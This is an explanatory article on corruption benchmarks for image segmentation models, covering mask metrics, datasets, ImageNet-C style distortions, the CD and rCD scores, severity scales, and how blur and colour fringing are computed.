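# Corruption benchmarks for image segmentation: how they are built, which distortions do most damage, and whether they predict real failures

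## What segmentation models do and what a corruption test asks of them

Image segmentation is the computer vision task of deciding which object or surface each pixel of a picture belongs to. Self-driving research uses it to tell road from pavement, and medical software uses it to outline organs in scans. Nearly all current segmentation programs are neural networks, and researchers have mostly trained and scored them on sharp, well-exposed photographs. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) attributes this to large datasets such as ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, whose pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people upload the shots that turned out well. Cameras on cars and robots also record the shots that turn out badly.

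A corruption benchmark measures the effect of this gap. Researchers take test images that already have correct masks and apply a computed distortion such as blur, sensor noise, colour fringes or artificial fog. They then run the model on the altered copies and record how much worse its masks get.

### Classes, objects and prompts

A mask is a grid the size of the image in which each cell holds a label instead of a colour. The label's meaning depends on the task. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) defines semantic segmentation as giving every pixel a class, such as "road" or "person", so three adjoining pedestrians form one patch of "person". In instance segmentation, the model finds each countable object and gives it a separate mask, with a class and a confidence score. Uncountable regions such as sky, grass and road get no mask. Researchers call the countable classes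 "things" and the rest "stuff". The paper proposes panoptic segmentation to join the two tasks, so that each pixel has both a class and an object number and no two masks overlap.

All of these models choose from a list of classes that the dataset's makers fixed in advance, so a network whose list lacks "dog" will label a dog as something else.

Promptable segmentation does not use a fixed list of classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes a click, a box or a rough mask from the user and outlines whatever is there, without naming it. A click is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, therefore required only that the mask be reasonable for at least one of the candidates. SAM produces three masks, typically for a whole, a part and a subpart, and ranks them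 by its own estimate of their quality. This means it can fail in a way that fixed-class models cannot. If a distortion changes the top-ranked mask from the shirt to the person, the score can collapse even though both outlines are good.

SAM 2 extended the method to video. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) then added concept prompts, which let the user type a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and get a mask for every matching object in the picture. A click in SAM or SAM 2 selects one object that the user has already found. With a concept prompt, the model also has to find the objects, so a distortion may make it miss whole objects as well as draw their edges less accurately.

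### Scoring a mask

To score a mask, the evaluator lays it over a reference mask, usually one that a human drew, and counts pixels. True positives (TP) are pixels that both masks include. False positives (FP) lie in the prediction only, and false negatives (FN) lie in the reference only. Three ratios follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the predicted mask that is right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the object that the prediction covers.
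- Intersection over union, IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap of the two masks divided by the area they cover together.

IoU is the strictest of the three, because both kinds of error enlarge its denominator.

On a clean image, a model's mask might cover 95 of an object's 100 pixels and mistakenly include 5 pixels of background. On a blurred copy, the mask might spread past the object's edge, covering 98 of the object's pixels and 42 pixels of background.

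| | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Blurred image | 98 | 42 | 2 | 98% | 70% | 69.0% |

Anyone who looked at recall alone would conclude that blur had improved the model.

The same pattern appears in real data. Wang, Zhao and Petzold (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of the Segment Anything Model (SAM)*, applied fifteen distortions to nine datasets. Under motion blur, SAM's recall rose by an average of 9.0 per cent relative to the clean images, while its precision fell by 19.2 per cent and its IoU by 17.4 per cent. Masks that extend past an object's edges and masks that include a whole neighbouring region would both produce these figures, and averages over nine datasets cannot distinguish between them. On undistorted satellite images of roads, SAM had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of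 0.13, so most of what it marked was not road.

The size of the object also affects IoU. Wrongly including a one-pixel rim of background around a square of 10 by 10 pixels lowers IoU to 69 per cent, while the same rim around a square of 100 by 100 lowers it only to 96 per cent. The same edge error therefore lowers the score much more for a distant pedestrian than for a bus. Accordingly, Vasiljevic and colleagues computed a second score from only the pixels within four pixels of a class boundary. Under their heaviest defocus blur, this score fell from 55.5 to 13.2 per cent.

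Most papers report a mean IoU (mIoU), but not all of them average over the same things. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) add up each class's pixel counts over the whole test set, compute one IoU per class and average across classes. Large objects dominate this score, as they warn. Wang and colleagues, whose datasets each contain one foreground class, score each mask and then average the scores, so small objects count for more. A five-point loss is therefore not comparable between the two papers.

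### The pictures

Corruption benchmarks rarely collect new images. They distort existing ones, and four datasets supply most of the material.

Cityscapes is the usual dataset for driving scenes. Cordts and colleagues filmed from behind a car's windscreen in 50 cities, most of them German, and labelled 5,000 frames pixel by pixel, which took more than an hour and a half per frame. Another 20,000 frames have coarser labels. Models are scored on 19 classes. The labels for the official test frames are secret, so outside researchers have to run their own tests on the 500 validation frames. The team deliberately avoided filming in heavy rain and snow, so a benchmark built on Cityscapes has to add bad weather artificially.

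ADE20K contains everyday scenes, indoors and out. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) lists 20,210 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test images, and its benchmark scores models on 150 classes. A single expert drew all the masks. When the same person relabelled 61 of the images six months later, 82.4 per cent of the pixels got the same label. For Cityscapes, where two different people labelled 30 frames, 96 per cent of the pixels matched. Inconsistencies in human reference masks limit the score any model can reach, but the limit is the same for the clean and distorted copies of an image.

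PASCAL VOC is older and smaller, with 20 object categories. Its 2012 edition has 1,464 training and 1,449 validation images for segmentation. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe COCO in *Microsoft COCO*. They built it from 328,000 photographs of ordinary scenes, with a mask for each individual object. Published counts of its categories and objects differ. Lin and colleagues planned 91 categories and reported 2.5 million labelled objects, whereas *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives 80 object categories, 1.5 million objects and another 91 categories of "stuff".

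### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a computed change to a test image that is not tuned against the model. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds the condition that the change alters how the image looks but not its content. This is easy to satisfy for a classifier, which only has to name what is in the picture, because a blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog. The condition is harder to meet for segmentation because the content also includes the frog's outline, which blur smears. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave this as their reason for thinking that blur harms segmentation more fundamentally than classification.

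An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change that an attacker has optimised to make one particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions:

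E over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every added pattern δ whose size stays below a small budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P[ f(x + δ) = y ]

For segmentation, IoU replaces the probability of a correct label. The first formula describes ordinary bad conditions, while the second describes a deliberate attack. Kamann and Rother (2019) excluded adversarial attacks from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* because they considered them typically unrealistic, but they also cite work in which training against such attacks made models more robust to many corruptions. Research on attacks has since moved on to models that take concept prompts, in papers such as *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026).

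In the first formula's average, Hendrycks and Dietterich weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies for a given camera, and their own benchmark gives every type of corruption equal weight.

Augmentation applies the same sort of image processing to the training images, so that the model learns to cope with variety. *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021), for instance, describes flipping Cityscapes frames left to right at random and jittering their colours to imitate changes of light. The same function can serve as a corruption in testing and an augmentation in training, and Vasiljevic and colleagues used blur in both ways. Their segmentation network, trained largely on sharp images, scored an mIoU of 70.0 per cent on sharp PASCAL VOC pictures and 23.1 per cent after defocus blur with a radius of eight pixels. They then continued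 the training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. The score on the blurred pictures rose to 43.0 per cent, while the score on the sharp ones fell by less than two points.

Both 23.1 and 43.0 are valid results. The lower one measures how well the network handles a defect it has hardly seen, and the higher one how well it has learned a defect it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the first, so they ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's own corruptions and to say so if they do. Kamann and Rother include this rule in their definition of robustness, which requires training on clean data and validating on corrupted data. The rule works for a network trained on the 2,975 training frames of Cityscapes, but less well for SAM, whose training set contains 11 million licensed photographs. Some of those probably have blur or noise in them already, in which case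 "clean" would only mean that nobody added any.

The last concept related to corruption is natural distribution shift, in which the test pictures are real but were taken under different conditions from the training pictures. Cityscapes contains a mild case. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation frames and tested it on subsets of the test set. It scored 4.5 points higher on frames from cold days than on the test set as a whole, and 0.9 points lower on frames from warm days. They attributed this to the softer light under cloud. The explanation is plausible, but cold days also differ from warm ones in foliage, clothing and perhaps traffic, and the dataset doesn't show the same scene in both sun and cloud. ACDC, a dataset of labelled driving images in fog, rain, snow and at night, contains much harsher shifts. A corruption changes one thing while keeping the scene and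 mask the same, so its effect can be isolated, but the change is simulated.

### From blur studies to segmentation benchmarks

Early studies mostly tested classifiers. In 2016, Dodge and Karam measured how Gaussian blur lowers classification accuracy, and Vasiljevic and colleagues added defocus, motion and camera-shake blur and included segmentation as a second task. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to random extremes. These results were hard to compare because each team chose its own distortions and strengths. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed set of 15 corruption types at five severity levels each. They found that although classifiers had improved over several years, they still lost almost as much accuracy under corruption. Kamann and Rother applied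 most of these corruptions to segmentation the same year. They added camera noise, lens blur and geometric distortion because they found the original set not realistic enough, and tested each model on almost 400,000 images made from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on SAM in 2023, within months of its release.

Researchers use corruption benchmarks to study which distortions do the most damage and whether the answer holds outside the test. The ranking of distortions depends on their strength. In the experiment of Vasiljevic and colleagues, for example, defocus blur lowered mIoU by 6 points at a radius of two pixels and by 47 at a radius of eight. They blurred every part of an image equally to simplify the analysis, and noted that blur in a real photograph can vary with the distance of the objects. A model's drop in mIoU under synthetic blur may or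 may not predict its drop under real blur.

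## How a benchmark is assembled and scored

A corruption benchmark usually starts from a dataset's validation set, whose images the model has not trained on. Researchers apply every corruption to every image at every severity level and reuse the existing masks as references. They then test a model trained on clean images and average its scores. For the 500 validation frames of Cityscapes, 15 corruptions at five levels produce 37,500 images.

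A benchmark's designers decide which corruptions to include, how strong to make them and how to reduce thousands of mask scores to one number. These choices affect which distortion ranks as the most damaging.

### The ImageNet-C suite

Most segmentation benchmarks borrow their corruptions from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the validation images of ImageNet to test classifiers. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

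- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete particles; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus; frosted glass; motion blur, from a fast-moving camera; and zoom blur, from a camera rushing towards an object.
- Weather: snow, fog, frost on the lens, and brightness, which stands for changing daylight.
- Digital: contrast; elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions; pixelation, from enlarging a low-resolution picture; and JPEG compression.

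Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the five severity levels as running from negligible to "pulverizing". The software also adds random variation within a level where it can, so each foggy picture gets a different fog pattern. They distribute the finished pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an ImageNet-C picture with Gaussian noise also contains a little JPEG compression.

There are also four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Developers can use these to check a model while they are still adjusting it and save the 15 main corruptions for the final test.

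### From classification to segmentation

ImageNet-C's code used a fixed image size, and many of its functions were written for square colour images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues rewrote it to accept images of any shape and the 2 to 3 per cent of PASCAL VOC and COCO images that are greyscale. They also enlarged the frost photographs to fit bigger images and replaced the external program that produced motion blur with their own code. Motion blur at severity 3 may therefore differ slightly between the two versions.

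PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C each include all 15 corruptions at five levels. The paper that introduced them mostly tests object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects, but it also scores instance masks on COCO and Cityscapes. It scores the masks by average precision (AP), which rewards a model for finding each object with a mask that overlaps the reference closely enough, averaged over several IoU thresholds. Under corruption, Mask R-CNN, a widely used instance segmentation network, kept 49.1 per cent of its clean AP on COCO and 30.5 per cent on Cityscapes. Part of the difference is probably because Cityscapes contains many small objects.

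For semantic segmentation, Kamann and Rother built a different suite of 19 corruptions. They kept 12 of the original 15, included all four extras and added three of their own.

| Group | ImageNet-C (15) | Kamann and Rother (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle, intensity-dependent |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, Gaussian, PSF |
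| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snow, frost, fog, spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Contrast, JPEG, brightness, saturation |
| Geometric | None | Barrel distortion |

All three additions imitate a camera more closely. Like a real sensor, the intensity-dependent noise model produces several kinds of noise at once and makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones, whereas ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise affects the whole picture evenly. For PSF blur, Kamann and Rother used lens-design software to compute three point-spread functions, which blur the picture more towards its edges. Barrel distortion, a form of radial distortion, bends straight lines outwards, and they applied it to the reference mask as well as the image.

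The three omitted corruptions are zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation, and the paper does not explain why it left them out. An elastic transformation would require moving the mask with the object, but Kamann and Rother did this for barrel distortion, and pixelation does not require it. Their results include no figure for zoom blur, the only radial blur in the standard suite.

Group averages are hard to compare between the suites because corruptions are grouped differently; brightness, for example, counts as weather in one and as digital in the other. Kamann and Rother's suite includes all four of the extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend for tuning, so a developer who follows that advice can no longer use the suite to test a model on unseen distortions. The journal article *Benchmarking the robustness of semantic segmentation models with respect to common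 corruptions* (Kamann and Rother, 2021) is easy to confuse with their conference paper, which has almost the same title.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) applied the original 15 corruptions to semantic segmentation on Cityscapes, ADE20K and PASCAL VOC. They used only severity 3 because, citing the earlier benchmarks, they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong to be informative. Using one level instead of five also cuts the computation to a fifth, from 37,500 Cityscapes images per model to 7,500.

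### Corruption Degradation and its relative form

The simplest summary of a model's robustness is its average mIoU over all the corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich objected to the equivalent for classifiers because some corruptions are harder than others: fog often hides an object, while a change of brightness seldom does. They therefore divided a model's error under each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early neural network for image classification. Kamann and Rother adapted the idea to masks. They define degradation as D = 1 − mIoU, and compare a model f with a reference model ref under a corruption c, adding up over the severity levels s:

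CD = Σ D(f, s, c) / Σ D(ref, s, c)

rCD = Σ [D(f, s, c) − D(f, clean)] / Σ [D(ref, s, c) − D(ref, clean)]

CD compares the errors in the two models' masks under the corruption, while rCD compares how much each model's performance drops from clean to corrupted images. For both measures, a value below 100 per cent means that the model did better than the reference.

Two of their networks serve as an example. Both use the DeepLabv3+ design but have different backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Xception-71 is large and accurate, with a clean mIoU of 78.6 per cent on Cityscapes. MobileNet-V2, the reference, needs roughly a tenth of the storage and scores 72.0. Under defocus blur, averaged over the severity levels, they score 60.9 and 49.0:

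CD = (1 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.490) = 0.391 / 0.510 = 76.7%

rCD = (0.786 − 0.609) / (0.720 − 0.490) = 0.177 / 0.230 = 77.0%

The same calculation for Gaussian noise gives quite different values.

| | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU, Xception-71 | 60.9 | 14.9 |
| mIoU, MobileNet-V2 | 49.0 | 6.4 |
| CD of Xception-71 | 76.7% | 90.9% |
| rCD of Xception-71 | 77.0% | 97.1% |
| Change from clean, Xception-71 | −22.5% | −81.0% |
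| Change from clean, MobileNet-V2 | −31.9% | −91.1% |

Under noise, Xception-71's mIoU is more than twice MobileNet-V2's, yet its CD is only nine points below 100. Both networks get most of the image wrong, so both degradations are close to 1, and so is their ratio.

Noise does more damage than blur at these settings, but its higher CD does not show this. CD divides a model's error by the reference model's error on the same corruption, so the reference model always scores 100 per cent. As Hendrycks and Dietterich intended, this removes the difficulty of the corruption from the score. PSF blur, for example, lowers Xception-71's mIoU by only 2.2 points, from 78.6 to 76.4, and that of the reference model, MobileNet-V2, from 72.0 to 70.5, which gives a CD of 80.0 per cent. Defocus blur lowers Xception-71's mIoU by 17.7 points, yet its CD is only 76.7 per cent. Ranking distortions by damage therefore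 requires the scores before division.

Being more accurate on clean images also improves a model's CD. Kamann and Rother tested GSCNN, a network with a separate branch for object shapes, and ICNet, which is weaker on clean images. Motion blur lowered GSCNN's score from 80.9 to 58.9 and ICNet's from 65.9 to 45.8. With ICNet as the reference, GSCNN has a CD of 76 per cent and an rCD of 109 per cent, because its masks are better than ICNet's under blur but its score fell further. The same pattern appears on ImageNet-C, where Hendrycks and Dietterich report that the classifier ResNet-50 has a mean error of 76.7 per cent of AlexNet's and a mean relative error of 105.0 per cent.

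rCD has the opposite fault, since it can reward a model for having little to lose. When Kamann and Rother removed the module with which Xception-71's network combines information at several scales, its clean mIoU fell to 73.9 and its mIoU under defocus blur to 59.5. Measured against the complete network, the reduced one has an rCD of 81 per cent, which looks like a large gain in robustness. Its masks are worse on clean and blurred images alike, and its CD is accordingly 104 per cent.

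rCD is also unstable when a corruption does little harm. For PSF blur, Xception-71's rCD is 2.2 / 1.5, or 147 per cent. Since the published scores are rounded to a tenth of a point, the true ratio could lie anywhere between about 131 and 164 per cent. Kamann and Rother left PSF blur out of their averages for this reason.

### Percentage change and the worst case

Percentage change from clean needs no reference model:

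change = 100 × (corrupted mIoU − clean mIoU) / clean mIoU

Michaelis and colleagues report almost the same quantity. They average a model's score over all corruptions and severity levels to get the mean performance under corruption (mPC), then divide it by the model's score on clean images. The result is the share of performance the model keeps, so keeping 49.1 per cent corresponds to a change of −50.9 per cent.

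Percentage change is not divided by another model's result, so it can be used to rank distortions, but it is less suited to ranking models. Michaelis and colleagues found that most corruptions, except blur, lowered a detector's score by roughly the same number of points whatever its backbone. On COCO, the Faster R-CNN detector fell from 36.3 to 18.2 AP with a small backbone and from 41.3 to 23.4 with a much larger one. Both lost about 18 points, but the larger network kept 56.6 per cent of its score and the smaller one 50.2 per cent, so the larger one looks more robust simply because it started higher.

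Low accuracy on clean images can also raise a model's relative score. Michaelis and colleagues trained one Mask R-CNN on street scenes repainted in the styles of random paintings, and another on a mixture of repainted and ordinary scenes. On Cityscapes, the network trained only on repainted scenes kept 49.2 per cent of its clean AP under corruption, against 46.3 per cent for the one trained on the mixture. But the network trained on the mixture would be the better choice for a car, because its absolute AP under corruption was higher, at 14.9 against 11.3.

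All these measures average over the severity levels, and an average can conceal a collapse. Agnihotri and colleagues wanted to know the worst result that a user should expect, so they defined the Generalization Ability Measure (GAM) as a model's lowest mIoU over all corruptions at one severity level:

GAM(s) = min over c of mIoU(s, c)

GAM₃ is the score at severity 3, and higher is better. Across the paper's models, GAM₃ rose and fell so closely with the mean over all 15 corruptions that the paper treats the two as interchangeable.

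That need not hold for every set of models. Kamann and Rother publish averages over severity levels, which can't be used to calculate GAM, but the minimum of those averages shows how such a score behaves. GSCNN's lowest average is 2.6, under impulse noise, and ICNet's is 6.3, under snow. ICNet therefore ranks higher by this measure, although GSCNN beats it on 12 of the 19 corruptions and by 40 points in fog. Ranking by the minimum also means comparing one network's performance in noise with another's in snow. Users whose cameras never produce impulse noise would learn little from that ranking.

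### Severity levels have no common unit

"Severity 3" means that a corruption is stronger than at level 2 and weaker than at level 4 of the same type, but levels can't be compared across types. Defocus blur is measured as a radius in pixels and Gaussian noise as the typical size of a random change in brightness, and no formula converts one into the other. Vasiljevic's team could have called either their two-pixel or their eight-pixel defocus blur "severity 3". If the designers of a benchmark had chosen a wider blur for level 3, blur would have moved up the ranking of most damaging corruptions without any change in the models. The ranking therefore applies only to the chosen settings.

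Image size also affects how severe a corruption is. A blur that spreads each point over 16 pixels covers 7 per cent of the width of a standard ImageNet picture (224 pixels) but less than 1 per cent of the width of a Cityscapes frame (2,048 pixels). Settings chosen by looking at small pictures can therefore be much milder on large ones. Enlarging the picture has a different effect on noise, which changes each pixel separately.

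A score averaged over five severity levels still depends on arbitrary settings, and on which levels are included. Kamann and Rother found noise so damaging that they averaged only the first three levels for the five noise corruptions, while using every available level for the rest. CD remains fair for comparing two models, since both get the same three noise levels, but the choice makes noise look milder relative to the other corruptions.

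Xception-71's average of 14.9 under Gaussian noise covers only levels 1 to 3. If stronger noise never improves the score, the average over all five levels must lie between 8.9 (if the model scores zero at levels 4 and 5) and 14.9. Gaussian noise is near the bottom of the table either way. Speckle noise, at 41.2, appears slightly less harmful than JPEG compression, at 40.2, but the order would reverse if the speckle scores at the missing levels 4 and 5 averaged less than 38.7, which is very likely because those levels are the strongest.

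### Candidate scales

Blur and noise can be compared on a common scale by measuring how much each changes the picture. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared change across all pixels. With brightness running from 0 to 255, adding 20 to every pixel gives an RMSE of 20, and so does changing one pixel in a hundred by 200. The first change makes the picture a little brighter and leaves all its outlines intact, while the second covers it in specks.

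Michaelis and colleagues tested whether measures of image difference such as RMSE track the damage to a detector on PASCAL-C. RMSE had a weak positive correlation of 0.45 with the share of performance kept, so corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to do less harm. They attribute this to fog and brightness, which alter the whole image but preserve local structure, and to impulse noise, which alters few pixels but does great damage. The structural similarity index (SSIM), designed to match perceived quality, correlated with performance at 0.48 in the expected direction, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

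A measure that correlates only weakly with damage can still be used to set the levels. If equal SSIM always meant equal damage, all corruptions at a given level would be equally damaging, and there would be no differences to rank. But the choice of measure largely determines the ranking. At equal RMSE, impulse noise will appear very damaging and brightness harmless. A measure that is more sensitive to specks would assign weaker impulse noise to the same level and narrow the gap. Nobody has an independent reason to prefer one measure to the other for this purpose.

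Human performance is a more natural standard. Researchers could strengthen each corruption until people make a fixed number of mistakes, and treat those strengths as the same level. A model that fails at a level where people succeed has room to improve. But Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people cope well with snow, blur and pixelation, so people would score near the maximum over much of the range, and the scale would not separate mild corruptions from moderate ones. They also cite experiments in which people and networks made different kinds of errors when naming objects in distorted pictures. For segmentation, volunteers would have to outline the objects, which is slow to do carefully even on sharp images.

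The third candidate is frequency in the field, where level 3 might mean the strength that a camera exceeds in one frame out of a thousand, for blur and noise alike. This comes closest to Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness, which weights corruptions by how often they occur, and it is what an engineer would most like to know. Existing datasets are a poor source for these frequencies because they label the condition but not its strength. Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos with weather labels, and found that frames marked "rainy" often showed only wet roads. The BDD100K validation set contained 13 foggy images. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since a distortion that occurs once a year may still cause an accident. A manufacturer could measure the frequencies for its own cameras on its own routes, but the levels would change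 with the lens, the exposure time and the climate.

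## How blur, colour fringing and other distortions are computed

Each severity level corresponds to a setting in a short computer function, such as a radius in pixels or a compression quality. The function takes the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and returns three altered grids. The ImageNet-C functions are public, and YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes an adapted copy that lists every setting. Different suites use the same name for different calculations, so a result for "defocus" or "contrast" means little unless the reader knows which function was used.

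### Blur as a weighted average

Most blur functions replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel, and the operation is a convolution:

I′(x, y) = Σ k(u, v) · I(x − u, y − v), summed over all offsets u and v

Here I is the clean picture, I′ is the blurred one and k is the kernel. The kernel's weights add up to 1, so blurring doesn't change the picture's overall brightness. Blurring a single white dot on a black background produces a picture of the kernel.

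In Gaussian blur, the weights fall off smoothly with distance:

k(u, v) ∝ exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²)

The setting σ is the standard deviation of the blur in pixels, and ImageNet-C uses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The kernel's weights never reach zero, so the software has to cut it off somewhere. *Bluring and Sharpening Images*, part of the guide to the image-editing program ImageMagick, recommends a cut-off of at least 2σ, because a tighter one leaves visible artefacts along sharp edges.

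The usual kernel for defocus blur is a disk with equal weights:

k(u, v) = 1 / (πr²) where u² + v² ≤ r², and 0 elsewhere

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, trace this kernel to geometric optics, in which an out-of-focus point becomes an evenly lit disk. ImageNet-C uses radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels and slightly softens the rim. A disk of radius r has a standard deviation of r/2 along one axis, so these radii correspond to 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pixels. Levels 2, 3 and 4 therefore have the same standard deviations as the same levels of Gaussian blur. This probably explains why Xception-71's scores under the two blurs, 60.9 and 60.4, are so close, and it means that a suite containing both in effect counts one distortion twice.

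Other suites use the name "defocus" for other kernels. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, which tests 17 corruptions, describes its defocus kernel as a circular Gaussian. Wang and colleagues list a Gaussian with a σ of 10 in a 35 by 35 pixel window, which cuts the kernel off at 1.7σ. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021) gives a Gaussian with a σ of 0.5 in a 3 by 3 window. That kernel leaves 62 per cent of the weight on the central pixel, so its blur would be barely visible. The ImageNet-C code uses the same values to soften the disk's rim, so the 2021 paper may have left the disk out of its description.

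Motion blur uses a line-shaped kernel. If a camera moves steadily while the shutter is open, every point on the line has equal weight, and the line's length is the distance the image moves during the exposure. ImageNet-C instead uses weights that fade along the line, which is set at a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees. Its original code uses ImageMagick's motion blur, which fades in one direction only, so an object gets a trail on one side. The replacement in YAMLE centres the kernel and smears the object both ways. At level 3, where σ is 8 pixels, the one-sided version also shifts the object's centre about six pixels away from its mask. Both versions blur near and distant objects equally, as *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) points out.

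Frosted-glass blur starts with a weak Gaussian blur. The function then swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, up to one pixel away at level 1 and up to four at level 5, and repeats the swapping up to three times. A second Gaussian blur softens the result, leaving straight outlines ragged as well as soft. The process is not a convolution, because no single kernel applies to the whole picture.

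### Two operations called radial blur

The function for zoom blur enlarges the picture by a series of factors s, crops each copy back to the original size, and averages the n copies with the original:

I′ = (I + Σ Iₛ) / (n + 1)

At level 5, the picture is copied at 11 enlargement factors, from 1.00 to 1.30 in steps of 0.03, and the copies are averaged with the original. The factor 1.00 leaves the picture unchanged, so the undistorted picture counts twice among the 12. A point 80 pixels from the centre becomes a streak 24 pixels long, reaching 104 pixels from the centre. A point 10 pixels from the centre becomes a streak of three pixels, and the centre stays sharp. Because the other 10 copies are all larger than the original, objects also grow on average, but a mask taken from the clean picture stays the same size.

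The steps suit small pictures. At level 5, the copies of a point 80 pixels from the centre are 2.4 pixels apart and merge into a streak. With the same factors on a Cityscapes frame, the copies of a point 700 pixels from the centre would be 21 pixels apart. A thin lamp post at that distance would appear as a row of faint, separate posts, which no real camera movement produces.

The other operation is rotational or spin blur, which averages copies of the image rotated by small angles about its centre to imitate a camera rolling around its line of sight. A point at distance ρ from the centre blurs into an arc of length ρθ, where θ is the total rotation in radians. At 80 pixels from the centre, a rotation of about 17 degrees gives an arc of 24 pixels, as long as the level 5 zoom streak.

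Zoom blur and spin blur both leave the centre of the image sharp and grow stronger outwards, but they affect different edges. Zoom blur smears the image along lines from the centre, and spin blur smears it across them. In a view through a windscreen, kerbs and lane markings run roughly towards the centre, so zoom blur smears them along their own length and leaves their edges fairly intact, whereas spin blur smears them sideways. Zoom blur does more damage to an upright post at the side of the frame, near the height of the horizon, because it smears the post sideways while spin blur smears it along its length.

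In image-editing software, "radial blur" can mean either a spinning blur or one that streaks outward. Photoshop's Radial Blur filter offers both, as Spin and Zoom, according to O'Reilly's *Radial Blur filter*. G'MIC, another image-processing program, uses the name only for the outward streaks, which Osgood, in *blur radial*, compares to an image exploding from a point. It calls the spinning version "angular", as Osgood explains in *blur angular*. ImageMagick used to call the spinning version "radial blur", although its guide described "rotational" as more accurate. The program later renamed the command accordingly, according to the support thread *What happened to -radial-blur*.

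None of the segmentation suites named so far lists spin blur under any of its names. The suites that copy ImageNet-C in full include zoom blur, as does *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, but Wang and colleagues omit it, as do Kamann and Rother. The "rotate" corruption in *Robustness Analysis* turns the picture once without blurring it. Other suites may well include spin blur, but these provide no results for a camera that rolls about its lens axis.

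### Blur from a real lens

Even a well-focused lens spreads each point of light a little. The standard model in wave optics computes this pattern, the point-spread function, from the lens's errors. A perfect lens would make light from all parts of its circular opening arrive in step. Let W(x, y) be the distance by which the light from one part of the opening runs ahead or behind, λ the wavelength, and P a function equal to 1 inside the opening and 0 outside. With F for the Fourier transform, the pattern in simplified form is:

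h = | F{ P(x, y) · exp(−2πi · W(x, y) / λ) } |²

If W is zero everywhere, h is a small bright spot. Other shapes of W produce a comet-like tail or a stretched cross. Müller and colleagues use patterns like these as the blur kernels in OpticsBench, a test for classifiers, and match their size to the disk-shaped kernels in ImageNet-C.

The function h also depends on where in the picture the light arrives, since W changes with the angle at which light enters the lens. One convolution for the whole picture cannot reproduce this, so the kernel has to change from place to place:

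I′(x, y) = Σ k(u, v; x, y) · I(x − u, y − v)

For their PSF blur, Kamann and Rother used the lens-design program Zemax to produce kernels of different shapes for light entering at 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Most of the light still lands in a central peak, which helps explain why this blur does so little harm in their results.

Object distance affects blur less in a car camera than in ordinary photography. According to Müller and colleagues, a car camera's lens blurs everything beyond several metres about equally, so blur depends more on an object's position in the frame than on its distance.

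### Colour fringes

Glass bends blue light more strongly than red, so a simple lens cannot focus all colours in the same place. In lateral chromatic aberration, the lens magnifies the red, green and blue images by slightly different amounts. If the red image is 0.2 per cent larger than the green one, a red edge lies 0.2 pixels too far out at 100 pixels from the centre, and 2 pixels too far out at 1,000. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) confirms that the effect typically increases towards the edge of the view. In longitudinal chromatic aberration, the colours differ in focus. When green is sharp, red and blue are slightly blurred, and this can happen at the centre of the picture too.

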